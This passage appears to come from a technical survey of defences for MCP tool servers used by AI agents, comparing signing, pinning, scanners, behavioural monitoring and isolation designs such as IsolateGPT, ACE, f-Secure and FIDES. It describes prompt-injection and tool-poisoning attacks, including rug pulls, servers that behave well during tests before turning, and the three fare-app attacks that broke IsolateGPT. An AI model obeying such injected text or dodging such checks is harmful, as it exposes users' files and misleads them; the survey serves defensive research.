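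Under ETDI, each supplier signs its own tools, and hosts get the suppliers' public keys from a registry or with the host software. In an OAuth-based variant, a trusted login service certifies the tools instead. ETDI can also restrict the order in which tools are called in a session. This directly addresses influence between servers, but a rule against calling send_mail after get_weather would block the packing-list request.

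*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central authority, a registry where every user, host, server, model and data source would register and receive a digital credential. The host and server would prove their identities to each other, a policy engine would check each call, and the server would sign its reply. Each call would also carry a delegation chain, a record of the people and agents on whose behalf the host makes it.

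This chain records who requested a call, which an ordinary call does not show, but it does not solve the confused deputy problem when the agent has been misled. In the paper's example, the chain names the user and then her agent. If a forecast misled the agent into sending an email, the forecast would not appear in the chain, and the email would look like the user's own request.

Under Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP, companies that make hosts, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains, would each run a certificate authority that checks a server's identity and signs a certificate for it. Each company would accept the others' certificates. A commercial supplier would prove that it controls its internet domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of an account on a package registry such as npm. The certificate lists the protocol features that the server may use, so the host need not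 rely on the server's own claims about them, whereas it does rely on the server's claims in tool annotations.

Each AttestMCP message also carries an authentication code that ties the message to the server, along with a timestamp and a one-time number that prevent an attacker from replaying it. The low attack rates reported for AttestMCP were obtained with data flow between servers also restricted, so they don't show how much the certificates and codes contribute.

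| Proposal | What is signed or authenticated | Who vouches for it | Tests against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested Tool-Server Admission | The server's identity and clearance | Signers chosen by the host's operator | Forged statements and tool names |
| ETDI | Each tool's full definition | The supplier or a login service | None reported |
| SMCP | Identities and replies | A central registry | None reported |
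| AttestMCP | The server's identity and features, and each message | Companies that make hosts | Combined with restrictions on data flow |

In the postmark-mcp case, a host that required Postmark's signature would have rejected the imitation from its first version. Under AttestMCP, however, the imitation's developer could have obtained a genuine certificate for their own npm account, and the user would have had to notice that the account was not Postmark's.

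AttestMCP could also have stopped the copies that stayed installed after the package was removed from npm. Its authorities are supposed to revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency. A host that checked certificates could then refuse to run those copies. Metere leaves rapid revocation to future work.

### What a pinned definition catches and misses

Pinning requires no outside authority. The host stores a hash of the definition that the user approved. A hash is a short string that ordinary code computes from the text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. Pinning would have caught the changed description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack.

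1. When the fact-of-the-day server first starts, the user approves its harmless tool. The host writes the definition in a standard format, computes its hash and stores it.
2. On the next start, the server supplies a description with the false story about how WhatsApp works.
3. The host computes the new hash and finds that it doesn't match.
4. The host keeps the new definition out of the context window and asks the user, ideally showing her the old and new text side by side.

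The check has to come before the model reads the definition, because this attack did not require the model to call the tool. Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, and its successor, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, offer this kind of pinning.

Suppose the weather company changes the code behind get_weather but not its definition. The tool still takes a location and returns text, but the forecast for New York now ends with an instruction to email the trip file to an outside address. The definition's hash still matches, so the host does not prompt the user.

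ETDI partly addresses such changes by letting a definition include a hash of the tool's interface contract, a formal description of the requests the tool accepts and the replies it gives. But a tool's behaviour can change without changing its contract. In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool later begins uploading financial documents from the user's computer. This needs no change to the contract, and the attacker is the supplier who provides the hash.

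If the server runs locally, the host can also pin the program. Users who had kept an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the line of code that copied their emails, but pinning a program also delays security fixes. The host cannot pin a remote server's program. Pinning a version also does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) reports responses that changed while the version pins did not, in three cases after the same versions were reinstalled.

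Shen and colleagues also list small, gradual changes as a kind of rug pull. Pinning would reveal each change, but the user might approve them all without noticing their combined effect. Harmless edits would trigger prompts too. If tool definitions change as often as the registry listings that Kraishan examined, many users will learn to approve the prompts without reading them.

*ProbeID* describes a way to recognise a tool by its responses instead of its description. When impostors copied a trusted tool's description, software that chose by description did little better than chance, while the behavioural check picked the right tool about 96% of the time. In a test with an assistant, a rug pull tainted 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it, which is still more than half.

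### How well scanners recognise hostile text

Scanners look for signs of an attack in a server's definitions, and sometimes in its code or live traffic. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner with three stages. Fixed patterns catch obvious cases, a neural network looks for subtler ones, and a language model helps make the final decision.

They compared it with mcp-scan, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model for both. They generated the attack texts or adapted them from public collections, and took the benign examples from a collection of MCP tool descriptions. Their published percentages imply a test set of 432 attacks and 621 benign descriptions.

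| Scanner | Attacks caught | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | 370 (85.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 419 (97.0%) | 36 (5.8%) |
| MCP-Guard | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) |

MCP-Guard had an advantage because its neural network was trained on the other four-fifths of the same collection. The attacks may also have been easy to spot. One of MCP-Guard's patterns caught 99% of the shadowing samples by looking for phrases such as "fake server", which a competent attacker would be unlikely to use.

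Hostile descriptions appear to be rare in published servers, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 descriptions are hostile. At the rates in the table, MCP-Guard would catch all ten but also flag about 640 harmless ones, so about one warning in 65 would be genuine. mcp-scan would catch eight or nine and flag about 16 harmless ones, so about one warning in three would be genuine. A user might therefore be better off with mcp-scan even though it misses more hostile descriptions, but its false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm.

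*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports much worse results for a scanner made by Cisco, which applied its built-in patterns to the tool lists of servers that the researchers had tampered with. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings did not help distinguish between them. The scanner missed reworded injections and could not detect changes made only in the code. The study counted a session as malicious only if the attack took effect, so some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings about tampered servers.

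*VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested the Cisco scanner on exploitable code flaws rather than malice. The scanner missed 95 of 130 vulnerable servers and flagged 32 of another 130 that had no known flaw of the kind tested. The false alarms arose because the scanner's language model classified tools by their descriptions, so it marked powerful but legitimate tools as unsafe.

Better detection would still leave threats in the host unaddressed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged that mcp-scan could apply to 83% of the threats they placed in registries and the supply chain, but to only 8% of those in the host, where text from different servers comes together.

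### Servers that behave well before they turn

Observing a server's behaviour can reveal hostile code behind an innocent description. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this at three points. Before the first real use, a language model generates sample calls that contain no user data, sends them to the server and checks whether the replies fit the description. While a tool runs, a sandbox restricts the server and records its file and network activity. Later, the system periodically compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier record.

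Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with six models and 76 malicious servers. It raised the average share of attacks that failed from 10.05% to 95.30%. It also wrongly flagged between 2.4% and 29.4% of benign servers on average, depending on the model, although Zhou and colleagues write in their summary that it avoids false alarms. The percentages suggest there were only about 17 benign servers, so these rates are rough.

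Testing before use worked worst against rug pulls, catching 2% to 55% of them, depending on the model. The later stages raised the total to 79% to 98%. This supports continued checking, but MCPShield is designed for servers that users run themselves. It could send sample calls to the remote weather service, but could not record what the service did on the company's machines. The sample calls are also flagged as tests, so a hostile server could presumably detect the flag and behave well during testing.

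*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), by the team that compared MCP defences, studof servers that return genuine replies for a number of calls and then start altering them. The team ran 360 tasks covering finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of the runs in which the model received an altered reply.

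They attribute this success to the trust that the honest replies built up, but the experiment doesn't establish that because they report no comparison with servers that were hostile from the first call. It does show that current models often accept false data from a tool. Attempts to steal data usually succeeded less often. An abrupt demand for secrets worked in 5% to 11% of runs, depending on the model, while the success rate for a demand spread over several calls ranged from 0% with GPT-5 to 55% with Claude Opus 4.8.

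Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that defences which judge each reply on its own, such as MCP-Guard, cannot detect such a turn. They did not test those defences against their attacks, so the claim rests only on how the defences are designed. The argument is convincing for plausible false data. If the weather server returns Boston's real forecast labelled as New York's, nothing in the reply looks wrong. The argument is weaker for a forecast that contains an instruction to email a file, because a scanner could recognise that instruction whatever the server had done before. The server's earlier good behaviour mainly helps it pass tests done before use.

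The paper's own defence, SHIELD, learns what is normal from a server's early replies, then checks later replies for missing fields, unusual numbers and implausible content. It reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It worked best when the attack noticeably changed the structure or values of a reply. When the server substituted genuine data about the wrong subject, as in the Boston example, attacks still succeeded in 74.0% of runs, down from 90.6%.

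The delay also helps the defender, because a server that behaves well at first gives SHIELD an honest record for comparison. An attacker could try to evade this by changing the data in steps too small to trigger an alarm, which the researchers leave to future tests. SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest replies on average. If the errors were independent, a task with ten calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

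All these tests used one server at a time and only tasks that retrieve information. The rates therefore measure how well a server can deceive the model, not how often it can misuse another server.

### Honest servers that relay hostile content

Even perfect verification would not stop an honest server, such as the user's mail server, from relaying a stranger's hostile message. Maloyan and Namiot think no protocol change can remove this limitation.

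Supporters of verification can reply that it reduces how many people can attack. It prevents an impostor from posing as Postmark, or an intruder without the supplier's key from rewriting a signed description. In the earlier illustration with ten servers, halving each server's risk would lower the chance that at least one is compromised from 18% to about 10%. That would be a real gain, but anyone who knew the user's address could still send her a hostile email.

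Verification can also make misconduct traceable, which may deter suppliers with a reputation to protect, but how much an investigator could learn depends on the records. Metere's log records decisions to admit or refuse servers and refusals of individual tools, but not the text of replies, so it would not show what a hostile forecast contained. AttestMCP's authentication codes would let the host verify that a message came from the weather company. The host could not use them to prove this to anyone else, because it shares the secret key and could have generated the codes itself.

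SMCP comes closest to providing usable evidence. Its servers sign their replies, and its log links each call to a user, an agent and a summary of the result. If the log also preserved the full forecast, the company could not easily deny having sent it. An investigator would still have to infer from the order of events that the forecast caused the email, rather than the user.

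## Separating what the model reads from each server

A sandboxed, signed and correctly authorised weather server can still return a forecast with a hidden instruction, because none of these controls changes what the model reads before it writes its next call. Several research designs divide the text so that the component that decides how to use the mail server never reads the weather server's output. Hosts in ordinary use don't seem to do this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) looked for isolation between tools in existing agents and found no deliberate attempt at it. One tool's results sometimes disappear before the next tool runs, but only because the host has summarised a conversation that had grown too long.

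### The browser as a model

Web browsers had a similar problem. A person may have her bank open in one tab and a stranger's site in another, and the browser runs code from both. The same-origin policy normally stops code from one origin (the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address) from reading another origin's data. The stranger's page can link to the bank but can't read her balance. This policy proved inadequate by itself, so browser developers added sandboxes and separate processes. Chrome's Site Isolation, for example, runs pages from different sites in different operating-system processes.

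Treating each tool server as an origin is a poor fit because people often connect servers in order to combine their data, as in the packing-list request, whereas the bank and the stranger's site have no need to share data. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, argue that a host can't simply sandbox each app, because to be useful an app may need to know what other apps can do, what the user said earlier and what data she has already supplied.

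They also point out that apps for language models communicate in ordinary language, whereas websites can exchange messages in an agreed format that the receiving site's code can check.

### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

IsolateGPT, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tries to let apps cooperate without sharing context. Its "apps" are much like plugins or tool servers. Each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, which has its own process, memory and instance of the language model. Spokes can communicate only through a central hub.

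Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a file from her cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request and the apps' descriptions. It picks the email app for the job and the drive app as a helper.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the email app and gives it the request, along with any personal data it needs and the user agrees to share.
3. The model in the email spoke works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which app will provide it.
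4. The hub's operator, which is ordinary code, supplies the format for such a request. With the user's consent, it passes the completed request to the drive app's spoke.
5. The file comes back by the same route, again with her consent.

The operator can reject a message in the wrong format, and code can check simple values such as dates. Free text is harder to check, so the user has to read it herself. The permission dialog warns her if the exchange wasn't part of the hub's original plan.

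Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,598 attacks: 1,054 from the InjecAgent benchmark and another 544 that tried to steal data from the system's own memory. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. The success rate would therefore be 7.6% if the user approved everything, but the tests didn't measure how often real users would heed the warning.

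The extra time was under 30% for 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%), but that figure is more favorable to the design than it appears because 42 of the 103 used no app.

| Type of query | Queries | Average time without isolation | With IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

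Requests that combine apps, which are the main reason to connect several of them, took about twice as long. These times exclude the time a user would spend reading permission dialogs, because the test granted permissions automatically. Model use cost 1.85 times the usual amount, measured on a tenth of the queries. The researchers expect optimisation to reduce both the delay and the cost.

### How one fare app got past the isolation

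In one of IsolateGPT's demonstrations, the user compares fares from two ride apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride is malicious and contains an instruction for the model to add $10 to Metro Hail's price. The attack worked in a shared context but failed in IsolateGPT, because the instruction affected only the model in Quick Ride's spoke.

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) then broke the isolation in three ways, using the same two apps. They are a different team from those behind *Les Dissonances* and *MCPHunt*.

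In the first attack, Quick Ride's description presents the app as a fare calculator but also contains an instruction to leave its rival, Metro Hail, out of any fare request. The planner follows it because it reads all the descriptions together. The user receives Quick Ride's fare and has no sign that the assistant dropped Metro Hail.

The second attack alters the price reported for a rival app. Both apps run, and Metro Hail returns its real fare. Quick Ride returns text that includes an order to repeat it word for word, so the model in Quick Ride's spoke copies the text into its answer. The model in the hub that collects the results then follows the copied instructions and reports a normal fare for Quick Ride and an inflated one for Metro Hail.

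In the third case, Quick Ride runs first and returns a claim that all fare apps are compromised and serve illegal activities. The hub's model abandons the task before calling Metro Hail. The user gets a vague message about a technical problem and no fare, although a working app was available.

All three attacks exploit places where one model still reads text from several apps. One such place is the step that combines results from independent apps. Wu and colleagues say this happens in an empty spoke, which has a model but no app, while Li and colleagues place it in the hub. The weakness is the same in either case, since some model has to read both answers to compare them.

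The first attack is arguably outside what IsolateGPT promised, because Wu and colleagues assumed that someone had vetted the apps' descriptions before the planner saw them. The other two are more damaging, because the design's purpose was to contain a compromised app's output. Li and colleagues demonstrated each attack but reported no success rates, so their work doesn't show how reliably an attacker could use these attacks.

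### ACE: planning before reading any app's text

Li and colleagues' remedy, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), finishes the plan before any app can influence it. It handles a request in four steps.

1. A model reads only the user's request. It invents the tools it would like to have, for example a fare calculator that takes two addresses and returns a number, and writes a short program that uses them. The program is in a restricted form of Python. The model doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
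2. The system looks for installed apps that could play the part of each invented tool. It first narrows the field by comparing descriptions numerically, and a second model then judges each remaining app separately. The text of Quick Ride's description is absent when the model judges Metro Hail, so it can't argue against its rival.
3. Ordinary code traces where the program would send each piece of data, before anything runs. If the user has labelled her bank details as financial and her email app as cleared only for personal data, the code rejects a plan that would pass one to the other.
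4. Ordinary code runs the program, with each app in its own container. An app's answer is stored as a value of the declared type, such as a number or a string, and never enters the prompt of a model that could act on it.

When several apps suit a step, ACE chooses the combination that needs the fewest privileges, such as access to files or the network. If combinations tie, it picks one at random.

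All three fare attacks and all 1,054 InjecAgent cases failed against ACE. An InjecAgent attack counted as successful if the attacker's app ran. Both sets of attacks need a model to read the hostile output and then choose another app. ACE has no model in that position, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the software follows its design.

ACE did less well on usefulness. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini for matching, it chose the right app and ran it without error in 75.2% of cases. With GPT-4o in both roles, it did so in 47.2%. Matching failed more often than execution, as one would expect when the plan is made without knowing what tools exist. The test didn't include an unprotected assistant for comparison, so it doesn't show how many failures ACE's precautions caused.

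ACE handles one request at a time, without follow-up questions. It supports only standalone apps, with suites of related apps left to future work. A typical MCP server is such a suite. A mail server, for example, offers both search_mail and send_mail. The user must also label every source of sensitive data. If she forgets one, the data-flow check will miss a leak from it, much as the guard in *MCPHunt* missed secrets from a server it wasn't watching.

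A hostile app can still be chosen for its own step if its description matches exactly what the plan asks for, even though that description can't directly lower a rival's ranking. That may be why the hostile helpers in *Les Dissonances* got past the defense in a small trial.

### Labels that travel with the data

ACE fixes the whole program in advance. Other designs let the model plan as it goes, but use information-flow control to restrict what it may read and do.

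#### f-Secure

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024; a different team from IsolateGPT's) describes f-Secure, a system that divides work between a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that chooses the next step. The executor is ordinary code that carries it out, and it may start a separate model for a job such as summarising a document. Every piece of information is labelled trusted or untrusted. A monitor, also ordinary code, stops untrusted information from returning to the planner, which receives only a reference such as "the output of step 1".

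In one test, the user asks the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify her manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two emails come from colleagues and give budgets of $724 and $1,024. A third, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. The monitor gives the planner only the colleagues' emails, which are enough for it to decide to notify the manager.

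f-Secure's guarantee concerns the sequence of steps. Let q be the user's request and π a possible sequence. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of the available information that agree on everything trusted and may differ in any way on the rest. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

An attacker who can change only untrusted text therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely.

Between 1.1% and 67.4% of InjecAgent attacks succeeded without protection, depending on the model and the wording, and none succeeded with f-Secure. Wu and colleagues marked every tool's output as untrusted in that test, so the planner read none of the hostile text.

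#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is close to both systems. According to Li and colleagues, it uses a custom Python interpreter to enforce fine-grained capabilities, which restrict where data may go and what it may affect while the assistant answers a request. The guarantee depends on the interpreter having no gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a comparable agent with a formally verified interpreter and reports several holes in CaMeL's defences that were found while building it. That agent was tested only on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. Some tasks still required relaxing the rules, though the system forces a developer to state each exception openly.

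#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that tracks both integrity and confidentiality. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When two pieces are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If the friend may read the forecast but not the trip file, she may not read a message containing both.

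FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only when reading it would make the context less trusted. The planner then gets the name of a variable that holds the result, and it can pass that variable to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading them, FIDES gives them to a quarantined model that has no tools and stores its answer in another variable.

For the packing-list request, the planner could call get_weather for New York, receive a variable in place of the forecast, and pass that variable to send_mail along with the friend's address. An instruction hidden in the forecast would reach the friend as text, but no model with access to tools would read it on the way.

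Before a consequential call, ordinary code checks two policies. The decision to make the call must rest on trusted information, and the recipients must be allowed to read what the call sends. A host can choose to enforce only the first policy, on the theory that users intend the disclosures they ask for. The packing list could then reach the friend without a prior label giving her access.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open a variable and act on its contents. With the checks on, which provided the guarantee, no attack succeeded against either. The variables made the assistant more useful under those checks.

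| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The first three columns of percentages show the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant, but that assistant ran under the same checks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks, the checked assistant 41.9% and the unprotected one 84.3%. Security therefore reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points with FIDES, compared with the unprotected assistant.

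Part of that loss occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the basic assistant grew to 16 points. Newer models might reduce the loss further, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

In this experiment, Costa and colleagues also knew which fields AgentDojo's attacks used, and they marked those fields as untrusted. A real host has no such list, so it would have to mark more data as untrusted and complete even fewer tasks, or risk trusting a field that an attacker can reach.

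f-Secure and FIDES have a larger gap against hostile tool servers because both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. They protect against the stranger's message that an honest mail server returns, but if the weather company puts its instruction in the description of get_weather, the planner reads it as trusted text. Of the designs with reported results here, only ACE plans without the suppliers' descriptions.

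### What a fixed plan does and doesn't guarantee

In an ordinary host, the model's next call depends on the user's words and the text from servers A and B. With a fixed plan, the choice and order of calls depend only on the user's words. Whatever the weather company writes in its forecast, it can't add a call to read_file or change the email's recipient. It also can't obtain the packing list through the location argument, because the plan has already set that argument to New York. This protection doesn't require a filter to recognise the hostile text.

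An untrusted server can still affect the contents of the calls. The user wants the forecast in the email, so a false forecast will be in the email too. Quick Ride can still report a false fare for its own service and win the booking. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The plan proceeds as intended, but the user's colleague receives a blank message. A host could refuse to pass untrusted contents to any consequential tool, but then it couldn't email a forecast at all.

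The plan also does not ensure that a permitted flow carries only what the task needs. If it passes the trip file to send_mail, send_mail receives the passport number as well as the packing list. A quarantined model could extract the list first, but it might include too much by mistake.

Some tasks, such as a request to pay whatever is due on a bill, have no fixed plan because the next step depends on what a tool returns. In AgentDojo, 20 of the 97 tasks are like this, most of them in banking and Slack. The designs handle these tasks in different ways.

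ACE lets the plan contain branches. For "email my friend if it will rain", the plan covers both outcomes, and the forecast determines which branch runs. The weather company can therefore control whether the email goes out, but it can't add another action.

FIDES can limit how much the planner learns. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and put any meeting in her calendar. The quarantined model reads the messages and may answer only yes or no, so the planner sees one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. Costa and colleagues consider a single bit unlikely to carry an injection. A stranger can still put a false meeting in the calendar, because the user effectively asked the assistant to accept meetings from anyone who emailed her.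 Their AgentDojo tests left out this restriction on answers because most of the tasks didn't need it.

f-Secure relies on trusted sources, as in the budget example. This works when the deciding fact comes from a colleague, but not when it comes from a stranger's invoice.

A tool's error message comes from its server, so a planner that never reads untrusted text can't use the message to correct a failed call. Even routine errors can therefore require an exception to that rule.

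FIDES blocks direct flows of data, but an observer can still infer private information from which tools the assistant calls. If the assistant contacts a clinic's server only when a private file mentions an illness, the call reveals that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because a strict rule would forbid nearly every outward call after the assistant had read anything private.

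### The cost in completed tasks

The published costs range from nothing to a large share of the tasks.

| Design and models | Tasks | Completed without the design | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT (GPT-4) | 21 LangChain questions that need several tools together | 95% | 95% |
| f-Secure (GPT-4 Turbo) | LangChain questions of the same kind | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| ACE (GPT-4o and o3-mini) | The users' requests in InjecAgent | Not measured | 75.2% |
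| FIDES with checks (GPT-4o) | Four AgentDojo environments | 84.3% | 50.0% |

These rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the benchmarks, models and definitions of success all differ. f-Secure's apparent gain probably comes from a single question out of 21. If Wu and colleagues treated those tools' answers as trusted, as f-Secure's default labels do, the planner could read everything and the restriction hardly applied. AgentDojo has more tasks in which the assistant must act on outside text, so it is a harder and more relevant test of how much the separation reduces task success.

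IsolateGPT's result also was not reproduced when f-Secure's developers tested an earlier version, called SecGPT, with GPT-4 Turbo. SecGPT answered 66.7% of the same kind of question, compared with 90.5% for an assistant without isolation. The developers were promoting a rival system, and the software may have improved between versions, but the claim that isolation loses no functionality depends at least on the model and the implementation.

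FIDES's loss of 34 points is close to the 32 that Maloyan and Namiot measured when they blocked all flows between servers. FIDES still allows many flows that a complete block would forbid, including the one in the packing-list request, so the two losses probably come from different tasks.

### Designs for MCP in 2026

The tests of these four designs used benchmark tools or LangChain's apps, not MCP servers. Work from 2026 comes closer to MCP, mostly by separating part of the context.

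*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the tool descriptions that f-Secure and FIDES trust. The researchers, a different team from Progent's, tested Progent and four other existing defences. They poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo environment, choosing tools that the assistant seldom used, to steer it toward sensitive tools such as the one that sends money. For Progent, they also added text to mislead the model that drafts its rules. The attack success rate stayed relatively high with every defence.

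Suppose the description of get_weather contains an instruction to send a copy of every message to an outside address. A poisoned description like this can influence every step, because it usually stays in the context throughout. Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, removes this influence once it detects a symptom.

1. The model proposes a call to send_mail with the outside address. Before running it, Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results.
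2. The call fails the check. Tool-Guard puts send_mail on a separate list of tools that others seem to have influenced, without assuming that send_mail is itself malicious.
3. From then on, it asks the planner twice at each step, once with the descriptions on that list and once with all the rest. When the planner considers send_mail, it no longer sees the description of get_weather.
4. Usually only one of the two answers is a usable call, and Tool-Guard checks that one. If both are usable, it takes one by a fixed rule or at random.

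The assistant can still email the friend, because no tool has been removed. In the tests, attack success fell to a negligible level, and the assistant used about 1.5 times as many tokens. That is much less overhead than FIDES adds, but the protection is narrower. Tool-Guard separates tool descriptions but includes the same summary of earlier results in both queries to the planner. Its check also accepts arguments found in those results, so an outside address that arrived in a forecast would pass that part of the check. Shi and colleagues say the method extends to MCP by separating whole servers instead of single tools, but their experiments used AgentDojo and ASB.

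*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies information-flow labels to MCP messages. Each result gets the label of its server's trust domain. Before calling another server, the host checks each argument's label and refuses the call if any label is higher than that server's clearance. This would keep a line of the private trip file from reaching the weather company, provided the host still has a record of where the line came from.

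The framework also calls for the host to flag cases where one server's data has influenced a request to another without authorisation. Such influence is much harder to detect in a shared context, because the model may act on a sentence without copying any of it. FIDES handles this by giving the model's output the labels of everything the model read. If a host did the same without hiding any results, a single forecast would mark every later call as suspect, including the email to the friend.

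*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* proposes a more complete division, in which each tool call gets a fresh context containing only the data needed for that operation. It argues that this is feasible but found no examples among the agents it studied. The host would still need a safe way to decide what each context should contain.

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would create a related problem in the browser by letting web pages offer tools to an assistant there. The same-origin policy doesn't fully cover an assistant that reads text from several origins and acts on all of it. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) adds a quarantined model that inspects tools' names, descriptions and results for injections but can't call any tool. Two of 80 attacks through tools' results succeeded. In both, a malicious tool name led the assistant to call the tool before the inspection had finished, so the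 paper proposes delaying every call until the quarantined model has checked all the text describing the tools.
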